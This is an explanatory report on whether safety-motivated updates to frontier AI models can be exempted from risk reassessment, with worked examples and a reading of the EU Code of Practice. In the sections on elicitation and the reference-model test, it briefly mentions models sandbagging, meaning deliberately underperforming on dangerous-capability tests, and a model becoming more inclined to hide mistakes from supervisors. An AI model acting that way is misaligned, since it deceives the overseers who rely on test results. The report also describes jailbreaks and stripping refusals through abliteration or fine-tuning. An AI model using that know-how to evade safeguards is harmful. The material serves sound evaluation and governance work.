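# Whether Safety-Motivated Changes to an AI Model Can Be Exempted from Reassessment

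## What reassessment is and which changes count as safety-motivated

Reassessment is a new round of risk testing on an AI model that has changed since its developer last tested it. Developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) test them before release for abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack. The models keep changing after those tests. A change is safety-motivated if the developer makes it after the main training and its only stated aim is to reduce risk. For example, the developer might train the model to refuse more requests or add a filter that blocks dangerous answers. The proposal to exempt such changes arises because full testing is slow and uses scarce expertise, which seems hard to justify for a change meant only to make a model safer.

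### How a model reaches its users

A language model is a neural network defined by a very large set of numbers, called weights, each of which sets how strongly one node in the network acts on another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, divides the making of a model into stages. The main stage is pre-training, in which tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips run for weeks or months while the network processes billions or trillions of examples and the training procedure corrects the weights after mistakes. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge. According to *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, a base model has no built-in safety behaviour and may fail to follow instructions.

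Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers fine-tune it on curated examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. They usually alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specification. Safety training happens at this stage, and so does much capability training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that recent capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from making models bigger. A single post-training run may serve both safety and capability, which complicates any rule that treats safety changes as a separate class.

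The developer then builds the model into a system. For example, GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content filters. After release, the developer keeps collecting feedback and updating the system, often by further fine-tuning.

Testing takes place at several points along this line, so the version tested and the version in use can easily differ. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes how the company saves copies of the model at various points in training, tests several of them, and bases its final judgement on the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. In 2025 the Financial Times reported complaints that OpenAI was testing intermediate "checkpoints" of models that it then continued to train. According to The Decoder's summary of the story, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates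 AI development*, a former technical employee considered this bad practice, and OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. OpenAI may well be right, but confirming this requires comparing the two versions. Updates after release further widen the gap between the version tested and the version in use.

### Capability, propensity and safeguard strength

Three different properties of a model can change when its developer alters it, and each needs its own test.

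Capability is what a model can do when someone tries hard to get its best performance. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing language models, defines dangerous capability as the model's potential to advance an adversary along a path to misuse. Actual harm also depends on other factors, such as the user's intent and any filter on the output. A dangerous capability test, which measures this potential, may consist of hard virology questions or a simulated network for the model to break into.

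Such a test is only as good as its elicitation, which means drawing out the model's best performance through prompting, tools or further training. If a model refuses a question in testing, the tester records a failure, but an attacker may later find a prompt that gets the answer. OpenAI's policy therefore treats the result of any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that seven address elicitation.

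Propensity is what a model tends to do in ordinary use. Testers measure it with behavioural tests, in which they give the model many requests or simulated tasks and count how often it complies with a harmful request, misleads the user or oversteps its instructions. Heavy elicitation would defeat the purpose of these tests, which is to see how the model typically behaves.

Safeguard strength is how well refusals, filters and other protections hold against determined misuse. In a safeguard test, testers rephrase a forbidden request, break it into innocent-looking steps or bury it in another context, and record which attempts succeed. A model can do well on behavioural tests and badly on safeguard tests. If it refuses 99 out of 100 plain requests but complies after a simple rewording, its propensity to help with harm is low but its safeguards are weak.

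The Claude Opus 5 system card illustrates the difference between capability and propensity. Anthropic tested whether the model could run a covert political influence campaign by itself. A version without safeguards fell well short of the required ability, which is a finding about capability. The fully trained model refused the tasks, which is a finding about propensity. Neither result shows how well the refusals would hold up against a skilled attacker.

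### Refusal training, harmlessness fine-tuning and safety classifiers

Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests. In its simplest form, the developer collects dangerous questions, pairs each with a polite refusal, and fine-tunes the model on the pairs, which changes its weights.

Harmlessness fine-tuning also changes the weights, but it rewards harmless behaviour more broadly, including careful answers to delicate questions and good conduct when the model works unsupervised. Often, people choose the better of two answers, or another AI system does so using written principles, and developers train the model towards the preferred kind. Because the reward covers so much behaviour, developers are less able to predict what the training will change. The Frontier Model Forum holds that current safety training alters surface behaviour and leaves the underlying capabilities in place.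 If so, a lower score after such training may reflect masking, in which measured capability falls but underlying capability does not.

A safety classifier is a separate system that reads a model's inputs or outputs and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Adding one does not change the model's weights. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, a 2026 system card, describes an example. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights, but Fable 5, the version for general release, has additional safeguards against misuse. Its scores are close to those of Mythos 5 when the classifiers do not trigger, but drop to about the level of an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, when they do.

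Even so, some classifiers depend closely on the model they guard. A linear probe is a small classifier that detects warning patterns in the model's internal activity, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that developers generally have to retrain probes for each new model version. Harmlessness fine-tuning could therefore make an existing probe less accurate, so a developer who makes this safety improvement may need to recheck the probe.

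### Helpful-only models and the case for testing twice

Developers measure capability with a helpful-only model, a version trained to follow instructions but not to refuse, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. They can make one by leaving out the safety training or by training the refusals away afterwards. The Swiss team behind the Apertus models describes a related method in *Apertus 1.5* (2026). For misuse tests, including those on weapons and disinformation, it tests each release candidate alongside an "abliterated" copy, whose weights have been edited to suppress refusals. The team wants to confirm that the dangerous capability is absent, whether or not the released model refuses.

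Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, made the general case for publishing results both with and without safeguards. Tests without safeguards estimate the worst case, in which an attacker bypasses them with a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round the refusals), through a fine-tuning service that the developer sells, or by stealing the weights. If the weights are public, anyone can train the refusals out. Tests with safeguards give only a lower bound on the harm someone could do through the product as offered, because new jailbreaks keep appearing.

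The results of capability tests and refusal tests need to be interpreted together. If a model has dangerous capabilities but strong refusals, the results may justify offering access through a guarded service and rule out publishing the weights. Weak refusals in a model without dangerous capabilities may be tolerable for now, but they are a warning about the next, stronger model. A model with dangerous capabilities and weak refusals should not be deployed in any form until its protections improve.

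Bowen and colleagues tried the idea on four models. They had no access to helpful-only versions, so they estimated capability from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger refusals. They then had a language model rewrite the questions as open requests, kept the 39 that a safety classifier marked as unsafe, and counted how often each model complied. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70 to 75 per cent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the unsafe requests and o1 with 10 to 15 per cent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered fewer questions correctly (55 and 45 per cent) and complied about as rarely as o1.

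*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), which deals with open models, calculates a model's "effective" dangerous capability by multiplying the rate at which it answers dangerous questions by its accuracy on related benign ones. Applied to the chemistry results, this measure gives roughly 0.36 for GPT-4o and about 0.1 for o1. Without refusals, both models would score above 0.7, so the difference between them comes entirely from refusals, which an attacker would try to remove. The measure is rough, and it overstates the danger if a model is less accurate on dangerous questions than on benign ones. The chemistry study is also small, and in a later summary, *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues call their cut-offs of 60 per cent accuracy and 20 per cent compliance arbitrary. The study demonstrates a method but proves little about the four models.

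One objection to testing twice is that a developer needs only one sound argument for safety. If the helpful-only model cannot do the dangerous thing, its refusals hardly matter. Bowen and colleagues reply that testing should also inform plans for stronger models. This is fair, but it makes the second set of tests useful for planning rather than strictly necessary for the current release. They also accept that a helpful-only model is itself a security risk, because somebody could steal it, and that their scheme addresses misuse by people but barely covers models that deceive their developers.

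Their argument is about reporting, but it also applies to updates. Successful refusal training should reduce compliance with dangerous requests without changing the capability of the helpful-only version. A developer who tests only the protected version will see lower scores and cannot tell from them what the model is still able to do. Developers often train for helpfulness and refusal together, so there may be no earlier copy of the model without the refusals, in which case they have to build one for the test. Old results from a helpful-only model apply to an updated product only to the extent that the two still share the rest of their training.

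### What a full round of testing involves

Anthropic lists four sources of evidence for its assessments of catastrophic risk: automated tests, uplift trials, attacks by outside experts, and third-party assessments. An uplift trial compares how well people perform a dangerous task with and without the model's help, so it needs participants, supervision and time. Anthropic can already leave out these trials for models it judges not to advance the frontier of capability, reasoning that the trials are unlikely to change the conclusion.

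Different risks require different outside experts. For *Apertus 1.5*, the developers gave early access to Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland to assess offensive hacking, to the defence ministry's Cyber-Defence Campus to assess overall risk, and to the Spiez Laboratory, a federal institute, to assess chemical, biological and nuclear risks. The team also tested the model manually in five languages.

The best-known figures for testing time come from the 2025 Financial Times report. GPT-4 had six months of testing, according to The Decoder, while testers of o3 had days. People involved complained of thin resources and less thorough work. OpenAI cited gains from automation and said it had struck a good balance. The two figures indicate a range more than a standard duration. Staffing figures are harder to find. Specialised tests can also require custom datasets and extra fine-tuning. A developer that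 updates its model every few weeks could not repeat a six-month programme each time.

### Exemption by motive, by type and by effect

An exemption could take several forms, and they differ in what a developer would have to show. (Laws, codes and company policies set their own triggers for reassessment.)

Under an exemption based on motive, the developer shows that it meant only to reduce risk. It does not have to test the model, and the evidence is its own record of its intentions.

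An exemption by type would rest on a list, made in advance, of safe kinds of change, which might include refusal training or new classifiers. An outsider can check this more easily, but the entries need careful wording. An entry such as "changes to safety classifiers" would cover loosening them as well as tightening them. For example, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 the same cyber safeguards as Fable 5, except that users at every access level can now search source code for vulnerabilities, which helps defenders.

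Under exemption by effect, the developer runs quick tests before and after the change and may skip full reassessment if nothing relevant has got worse. This takes more work than declaring the change's purpose but much less than running uplift trials.

Suppose a developer learns of a jailbreak that extracts advice on chemical weapons and responds by training the model on several thousand new refusal examples. The update is clearly meant to reduce risk, so it qualifies for an exemption based on motive. But the Frontier Model Forum warns that this kind of patching can cause over-refusal, in which a model declines legitimate requests such as medical questions. Suppose the model now refuses questions from patients and nurses about drug doses that it used to answer soundly. The update then fails to qualify for an exemption based on effect if the quick tests include such questions, but qualifies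 if they cover only chemical weapons.

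## The argument for an exemption and what it can prove

A developer arguing for an exemption would probably begin with the training data. Refusal training supplies dangerous questions but no answers to them, so it is hard to see how it could teach a model to culture a virus. The earlier capability result should also still stand if it came from a helpful-only model, because adding refusals to the product does not change what that test measured. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, calls for this kind of test, run at the highest settings and with the best tools available. Reassessment would also delay the fix, and people would keep using the flawed model in the meantime.

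A rule requiring full reassessment could also discourage safety work. If every fix needs weeks of testing, developers have a reason to delay fixes until the next major release or skip small ones.

The points about training data and the earlier test concern capability only. Stating them formally makes it easier to see what they assume.

### A bound on capability

Let C(M, B) be the highest score on a dangerous capability test that anyone could get from model M by spending effort B on elicitation. Effort includes prompting, tools and further training, all counted in one unit, such as dollars. The safety change costs s and turns the original model, M0, into M1. Then:

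C(M1, B) ≤ C(M0, B + s)

This notation is a reconstruction and does not come from any company's policy. C(M1, B) is the best score that the most skilled possible attacker can reach working on M1 with a budget of B. If the same attacker starts from the original model, M0, with a budget of B + s, they can spend s on making the safety change themselves, which turns M0 into M1, and then spend B exactly as before to reach the same score. The best score from M0 with the larger budget is therefore at least C(M1, B), and it may be higher because the attacker could skip the safety training and put the whole budget into elicitation.

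The bound allows M1 to be more dangerous than M0 at the same budget. For example, safety training might make a model follow complicated instructions more carefully, which would help an attacker who got round the refusals. But the increase in danger cannot exceed what the attacker would gain by spending an extra s on M0. If the change costs $20,000 and the attacker has $2 million, that is one per cent more spending, which should matter little unless the score jumps at that point.

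After ten safety changes, the right comparison is with M0 given a budget of B plus the costs of all ten, so an exemption that is sound for one change becomes weaker with each further change.

### What the bound assumes

Nobody can observe C, because a test gives only a lower bound on it. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) gives an example from CyberSecEval 2, a set of test tasks on finding and exploiting software flaws. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5 per cent of one common type, buffer overflows. Project Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding (the surrounding software that lets a model use tools and work in steps), and the model exploited 71 per cent on a single attempt and 100 per cent with several attempts. A developer who had put the first result on the right-hand side of the inequality would not have had a valid bound.

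A test score can serve as an upper limit only if the testers are at least as good at elicitation as the people they stand in for. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* calls such a stand-in a "bounding adversary". In its example, a red team (testers who play the attacker) of 100 full-time contractors probably has more people and more skill than all the lone-wolf terrorists likely to try. No team could stand in for the whole machine learning research community, which is a problem for models with public weights. Elicitation methods also improve after the test, so Redwood Research recommends repeating evaluations from time to time. This reason to retest applies even if the developer never changes the weights.

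A helpful-only model can underperform too. It may have picked up a general aversion to harmful tasks, or it may sandbag, deliberately doing badly to look safer. Redwood Research expects helpful-only training to remove the general aversion if the training includes some dangerous tasks, but it could miss sandbagging confined to a few strategically important ones. The remedy is to train the model on the dangerous task itself. Researchers have built models with deliberately hidden skills to check whether such training recovers those skills.

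The earlier test must also have allowed for retraining, because the proof assumes that the attacker can retrain M0. If testers used only prompts, their score is weak evidence of what M0 could do after further training, including safety training. M1 might then do better than M0 under the same prompts without contradicting the inequality.

The cost s is also easy to understate. Suppose a developer hires virologists to write 5,000 realistic requests for help with a pathogen, each with a note explaining which step is dangerous and why. The training run may cost only a few thousand dollars in computing, but an outsider making the same change would also have to hire the virologists, if any would agree. The relevant s is the outsider's cost, which could exceed B. The notes may also add knowledge the model lacked. Short refusals carry much less of this risk than explanations, although an expertly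 written question can contain useful details too. Someone therefore has to read the safety data before relying on the bound.

Even when all these conditions hold, the bound covers only capability, not how the model tends to behave or how easily someone can get past its safeguards. Further training can also change behaviour that it did not target. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a general upgrade rather than a safety fix, Anthropic found that the model did not advance the company's capability frontier. It also found that alignment risk (the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions) was very low, but higher than for previous Sonnet models. A developer looking only at capability would have had no reason to expect that increase.

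### A worked example with a safety margin

Developers leave a margin to allow for the gap between a model's measured score and its true maximum. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), they set the margin either in months or in "effective compute", which is training computation adjusted for better methods. They then choose a test result that would show the model to be at least that far from the threshold. In an example protocol from METR (2024), testers instead raise the measured score to allow for later elicitation or scaling, then compare the adjusted score with the threshold.

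In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, a score of 60 would count as dangerous. The developer allows a margin of 12 points, 10 for better elicitation after release and 2 for the safety change. The developer could have run the original test on a helpful-only model or on a model that refuses half the questions.

| | Helpful-only model | Refusing model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions attempted | 100 | 50 |
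| Correct answers | 40 | 20 |
| Possible score without refusals | 40 | 20 to 70 |
| Score plus margin | 52 | 32 to 82 |
| Below the threshold of 60? | Yes | Unknown |

With the helpful-only result, the developer can skip a new capability test, provided that the 12-point margin is large enough. The developer could not have skipped the test with a measured score of 50, because adding the margin would give 62.

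The refusing model's lower score of 20 doesn't show that it is safer, because the test didn't measure whether it could answer the 50 questions it refused. It might have gotten anywhere from none to all of them right. A developer could assume that it would have done as well on those as on the rest, which gives 40 again, but models are likely to refuse the most dangerous questions, and the score on those matters most. A developer with only this result needs a new test, and would have needed one even without the safety change.

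The margin also limits how often the developer can use the exemption. If each safety change uses 2 points of the margin, the adjusted helpful-only score reaches 58 after four changes and the threshold after a fifth.

The calculation is no use for a threshold the model has already crossed. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* reports that the company treats Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having what it calls CB-1 capabilities, and gives it the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as Claude Opus 5. Showing that an update had not raised the model to CB-1 would be pointless. The important question is whether the protections still work, and the bound could help only with the next threshold up.

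### What a delay costs

Assessing the argument from delay requires a separate set of numbers, which are again invented. Suppose a flaw in a released model causes 10 serious harms a day and reassessment takes 14 days. Waiting for reassessment then allows 140 harms. Suppose also that the fix might introduce a new fault that would cause 5,000 harms if nobody caught it before release.

If the test always catches such a fault, waiting reduces expected harm when the probability of a fault is greater than 140 divided by 5,000, or 2.8 per cent. If the test catches only half of them, waiting prevents half as much expected harm, and the probability has to exceed 5.6 per cent. Longer tests increase the required probability. METR designed its protocol so that a small team could complete it in around a month with a few million dollars. In this example, a 30-day wait would allow 300 harms, so waiting for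 even a perfect test would reduce expected harm only if the probability of a fault exceeded 6 per cent.

Rare faults strengthen the case for releasing at once. If a fault appears in one conversation in 100,000, testers who run 1,000 conversations have about a 1 per cent chance of seeing it. In the 14-day example, the break-even probability would then be 280 per cent, so waiting could never be the better choice. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves a general result of this kind. For any limit on the number of independent trials, there is a rate of harm below which a clean result is not informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts. Testers who cannot run more trials can instead make each one more likely to reveal the problem. A short test aimed at the fault that a particular fix is likely to cause may therefore be worth more than a long general one.

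The calculation compares only two options, releasing the fix untested and withholding it until testing is finished, but developers usually have others. One is to release the fix immediately and test it while people use it. If the 5,000 harms from a fault would occur evenly over 100 days, a fault that testers discover on day 14 will have caused 700. Waiting would then prevent at most those 700 harms while still allowing 140, so even with a perfect test it reduces expected harm only if the probability of a fault is above 20 per cent. This option requires the developer to be able to withdraw the update, which is impossible if it has published the weights. Another option is to switch off the flawed feature during the test. That prevents most of the harm that waiting would allow, although people with legitimate uses lose the feature for two weeks.

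The argument from delay is strong for a small, reversible fix to a flaw that is doing harm now. It is much weaker if the flaw is theoretical, or if the fix involves broad retraining that could go wrong in many ways. In either case the developer has to estimate the probability of a fault, and can't get that estimate from the fact that the fix is meant to improve safety.

### Arguments for lighter and heavier retesting

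Some calls for lighter rules are about paperwork as much as testing. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, objected to a proposal that developers report every six months on whether their safety frameworks were adequate and being followed, on the grounds that this would divert safety researchers into producing redundant documents. It called for developers to update their reports on a model only after "major shifts in a model's risk profile". The complaint about wasted effort is reasonable, but a developer may not know whether the risk profile has shifted until it has tested the model.

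OpenAI uses a presumption close to the capability bound. If it fine-tunes a model it has already found to be below its "High" capability threshold, the new version ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. This presumption applies regardless of the motive for fine-tuning. It may change, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting its safety framework.

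Automation makes a middle course possible. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a growing set of automated evaluations meant to keep up with more frequent model improvements, and slower expert studies to check that these evaluations measure the right things. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company may run "lighter-touch" evaluations when it releases an updated model, to decide whether the model needs more safeguards or a new report. If automated tests are cheap enough to run on every update, the dispute is mainly about expensive work such as expert red-teaming and laboratory studies.

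METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) questions the emphasis on release for a different reason. Someone can steal a model's weights, or an employee can misuse the model, before it is publicly released. The paper recommends earlier testing, better security, internal monitoring and more transparency instead of additional pre-release tests, though it accepts that developers should keep the tests they already run. This suggests a trade-off for safety updates, because a team that spends a month retesting a refusal patch is not testing the next model. The patch also makes little difference to a thief, who can train the refusals out.

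By contrast, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes an evaluation as valid until the next discrete update, after which the model needs evaluating again. That rule makes no exception for safety changes. It is simple to enforce, but it would be very expensive for a developer that updates often if every update required a full round of evaluations.

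*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) would tie retesting to fixed time intervals and to the effective computation used in training. It gave one company's framework a score of zero for evaluation frequency, although the company had promised to retest before "major updates that could meaningfully enhance underlying capabilities". The score seems harsh, but the criticism is reasonable for safety changes. Developers do not expect these changes to enhance capabilities, so a long series of them might never trigger a test under that promise. Testing at fixed intervals would cover the series without anyone having to classify the changes.

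### Testing the most capable version

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, argues in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* that companies should test both the ordinary model and versions trained to do as well as possible on a particular dangerous task, such as designing a new bioweapon. He argues that even a good test of the ordinary model alone will underestimate what someone could eventually get out of it. Adler found that only OpenAI had committed to such testing, and that there was limited public evidence of it keeping the commitment.

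OpenAI did something of this kind for gpt-oss-120b, a model with public weights. It trained the model further, as an attacker might, to see whether it could reach the "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk or for cybersecurity. OpenAI called this malicious fine-tuning. METR's *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025) examined the method but not the decision to release the weights.

A reader of Adler's post objected that the most capable version of a model does not exist yet when a company releases it, because outsiders later build better scaffolding. That is true, so a margin is still necessary. The reply in the same discussion was that companies sometimes already have specialised versions in house and do not seem to test those either.

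Adler's proposal would add work to the first round of testing but could reduce it in later rounds. Suppose a developer has trained a version specifically for dangerous biology, made it as capable as it could, and still found it well below the threshold. Training on a few thousand refusal examples is unlikely to produce a more dangerous model than that one. The developer has already explored much of what the right-hand side of the inequality covers. If it had only tested the released model with prompts, it would have no such result, and its case for skipping the next test would be weaker.

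### Motives and mixed updates

Any exemption for safety changes gives developers a reason to describe their changes as safety work, and they can do so without lying. An engineer who trains a model to reason more carefully about difficult requests may sincerely regard this as safety training, even though it may also make the model better at planning an attack. An outside auditor can inspect training data, measure the size of a training run and compare test results, but has no comparable way to check what the developer intended.

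Commercial pressure makes it harder to rely on a developer's own description of an update. METR warns that developers may have ample opportunity, and face intense pressure, to design new evaluations that give the result they want. Labeling an update is easier than designing a misleading test. In his newsletter *Clear-Eyed AI*, Adler has proposed a minimum testing period for frontier models so that a company does not fall behind by being careful. An exemption based on motive would weaken such a rule, because a company could gain time on its rivals by calling its update a safety fix.

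Many updates have more than one motive. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast model card* (2025) says that after pre-training, the company trained the model on various tasks and tool use together with demonstrations of correct refusals. It ran its evaluations on a "near-final" version. xAI was not claiming an exemption, but it would be hard to isolate the safety change, because all of that training shaped the same weights. xAI's *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026) avoids some of the difficulty by reporting results for the final deployed version unless otherwise stated, although outside evaluators tested the refusal policy on an early snapshot.

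A developer could still apply the capability bound to a mixed update, but s would have to include the whole training run and its data. If the run taught the model to use new tools as well as to refuse, an outsider might need a lot of money and expertise to reproduce it, and the margin would have to be correspondingly larger. To keep the smaller margin, the developer would have to train the refusals separately and save copies of the model from before and after that training, so that someone else could check what had changed.

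## What laws, codes and company policies require after a safety change

The main rules for updated AI models depend on what changed in the model, and hardly at all on why the developer changed it. The European Union has the most detailed rules. In the United States, developers largely choose their own triggers for reassessment. Medicine does have rules that give safety changes special treatment, and US medical regulators have long dealt with software patches and new drug warnings.

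### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risk, the risk of large-scale harm from those models' capabilities. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on updates.

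That chapter, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), sets two levels of testing. A developer must complete a full assessment at least before placing a model on the EU market. In this assessment, the developer identifies the risks, analyses them with rigorous evaluations, decides whether they are acceptable and explains the decision in a Model Report for the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules. Between full assessments, the developer runs lighter tests, which can be automated, at trigger points such as a date or a stage of development. It must justify these trigger points in advance.

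The difference between the two levels matters for a safety fix because a full assessment is slow. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is an appropriate time for most evaluations. That is about 28 calendar days, twice the wait in the earlier worked example.

### When an update triggers a full assessment

Measure 7.6 requires a developer to update its Model Report, and redo the full assessment behind it, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for calling the risks acceptable "has been materially undermined". Such grounds include a material change in the model's capabilities, propensities or affordances (what its setting allows it to do, such as which tools it can use). The Code lists further post-training as a possible cause of such a change.

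Refusal training is a form of post-training meant to change a propensity. Suppose an update cuts how often a model complies with plain requests for help with chemical weapons from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent. A hundredfold change is hard to call immaterial. The Code lists a material change in propensity as a ground in itself for a full assessment, so its literal wording requires one here. The Code's purpose probably does not require one, because extra refusals can hardly undermine a case that the model's risks are acceptable.

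The Code gives some support to the second, purposive reading. It directs signatories to interpret every measure in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk, and to keep their scrutiny in proportion to the risk. But that aim is also a reason to check whether the training changed anything else. The glossary doesn't settle the question, because it defines "appropriate" but not "materially". For a small refusal update, the second reading seems better as long as the lighter tests find nothing unexpected.

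If a full assessment is necessary, its deadline depends on the trigger. After a serious incident, for example, the developer has "a reasonable amount of time" to finish, but for a deliberate change to the model, the developer must finish before releasing it. Measure 7.6 has no separate timetable for urgent safety fixes. The Code lets a developer acting in good faith send the report up to 15 business days late, with an interim version in the meantime, but the deadline for the assessment itself stays the same.

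Regular reporting duties limit how long a series of small safety changes can go without a full assessment, even if no single change triggers one. At least every six months, developers must send the AI Office a new report on their most capable models, based on a full assessment. They can skip the report if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances "have not changed" since the last one. The exception does not say "materially changed", and a refusal update changes propensities by design, so a developer that has made one would seem to lose this exception. Developers can also skip the report if they plan to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer".

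### Safeguards added because the risk was unacceptable

The Code is much clearer about a developer that adds safeguards after finding a model's risks unacceptable. Measure 4.2 requires the developer to identify and analyse the risks again and decide whether they are now acceptable. Measure 1.2 also requires it to restart the process. A safety-motivated change therefore creates a duty to reassess in this situation, where the developer wants to release a model it had judged too risky and is relying on new safeguards that nobody has yet tested.

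In another round of assessment, developers may reuse any part of an earlier one that is "still appropriate". A dangerous capability test on a helpful-only model is a good candidate for reuse, to the extent that its result still bounds the changed model's capability. Old safeguard tests are poor candidates because the safeguards have changed. The more a developer's decision depends on safety measures, the more thoroughly the Code requires the developer to test them, including against jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks. The decision depends almost entirely on a model's refusals and filters if they are all that prevents it from giving serious help with a biological weapon.

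Under the glossary's definition, a "model" in risk assessment generally covers the most advanced versions, the corresponding versions with few or no safeguards, and the versions in wide use. A refusal update replaces the version in wide use but does not change the old unsafeguarded version. The developer can therefore still rely on its earlier results for the unsafeguarded version, unless the safety training also changed what someone could get the new version to do.

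### The "similarly safe or safer" test

The Code reduces a developer's duties for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one it has already assessed. A talk on FAR.AI's website, *The EU Code of Practice*, gives the example of a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models at the same time. If the company can demonstrate that Opus is safe and gives Sonnet similar safeguards, it can build on its work on Opus. The rule was evidently useful for families of models, and nothing in it excludes updates. The Code's glossary treats "model" as a single version in these comparisons, so a developer can compare an updated version with its predecessor.

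The predecessor must first qualify as a "safe reference model". The developer must have completed a full assessment of it, found the risks acceptable and sent the AI Office its report. It must know enough about the model, which the Code assumes if the developer built it, and there must be no other reasonable grounds to think the risks unacceptable. The updated version then has to meet three conditions in Appendix 2.2, separately for each systemic risk:

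1. The developer does not foresee any materially different scenario in which the risk could arise.
2. The new version scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks. The developer can disregard a negligible margin of error, and minor capability increases that do not materially raise the risk.
3. No known difference between the versions, including differences in propensities and safeguards, could reasonably be expected to raise the risk materially, and there are no other reasonable grounds to believe that it has risen.

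A refusal update would usually meet the condition on scenarios, and it could meet the benchmark condition only because refusals mask the model's capabilities. The Code guards against this indirectly by requiring developers to run the benchmarks to the standard in Measure 3.2, which includes strong elicitation. A developer should therefore compare helpful-only versions of the two models.

The condition on differences also has a weakness, because it covers only known differences. Suppose refusal training also makes a model more inclined to hide mistakes from the people supervising it. A developer that never tested for this would not know of the difference and would have little reason to suspect it. The Code requires a safety margin wide enough to allow for measurement errors and missing information, but it doesn't list the behavioural tests a developer should run. A developer may therefore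 rely on the margin instead of running fairly inexpensive tests.

Urgent fixes raise a more awkward problem. Suppose someone finds a jailbreak that extracts advice on biological weapons from a released model, and the developer trains the model to refuse it. The jailbreak may well be reasonable grounds to think that the old version's risks are unacceptable. If so, the old version can no longer serve as a safe reference model. Even if the new version were plainly safer, it would not qualify by comparison with the old one, and the developer would need a different reference.

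The Code's conditions are looser for older models. A model that was on the market before July 2025 can serve as a reference without having had a full assessment under the Code, as long as the developer knows enough about it and has no other reason to think it unsafe. Comparing a new version with such a model may show only that the new version is no worse than a model that was never assessed to the Code's standard.

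If each version may differ negligibly from the previous one, the differences could add up over successive updates. Requiring the reference model to have completed a full assessment should prevent this. But the Code also allows a reduced assessment for similarly safe models, and it is unclear whether a version assessed that way can serve as the reference for the next. A cautious developer would keep comparing new versions with the last fully assessed one.

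Qualifying under Appendix 2.2 mostly reduces outside scrutiny. The developer no longer has to bring in independent evaluators before release, give them free access to the model afterwards, or publish a summary of its Model Report. It can also skip the six-monthly report if the model qualifies for every systemic risk the developer has identified. But the main rule in Measure 7.6 still applies, and the developer has to justify to the AI Office its claim that the model qualifies. METR's (2025) sample framework for companies that follow the Code treats the comparison with the reference model as part of risk assessment, which seems right. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

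### Applying the Code to a refusal-only update

How much testing a refusal update needs depends largely on why the developer called the model's risks acceptable. If the reason was that the model is far below the danger threshold even without refusals, that reason still holds after more refusals are added. The developer can then probably run the lighter tests, release the update and cover it in the next six-monthly report.

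If the model is above the threshold, the developer's argument depends on the model's refusals and other safeguards. An update that changes the refusals therefore affects that argument, even if the developer expects the refusals to become stronger. Training a model to resist one jailbreak might make it more vulnerable to another. New safeguard tests seem necessary, although the developer may be able to reuse its capability results.

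The Code does not make clear whether a developer must finish a new assessment before patching a flaw that is already causing harm. After a serious incident, the developer has a reasonable time to complete a new assessment. But the patch is a deliberate change to the model, and if it triggers its own assessment, the developer must finish that one before release. Both rules could apply to the same incident. Measure 4.2 partly resolves this, because it requires a developer facing unacceptable risks to restrict or withdraw the model as necessary. The developer could switch off the affected feature, test the patch and then restore service. If it can't isolate the flaw this way, releasing the patch after a short round of tests would often do less harm than leaving the old version in use for another four weeks, but Measure 7.6 does not clearly permit such an early release.

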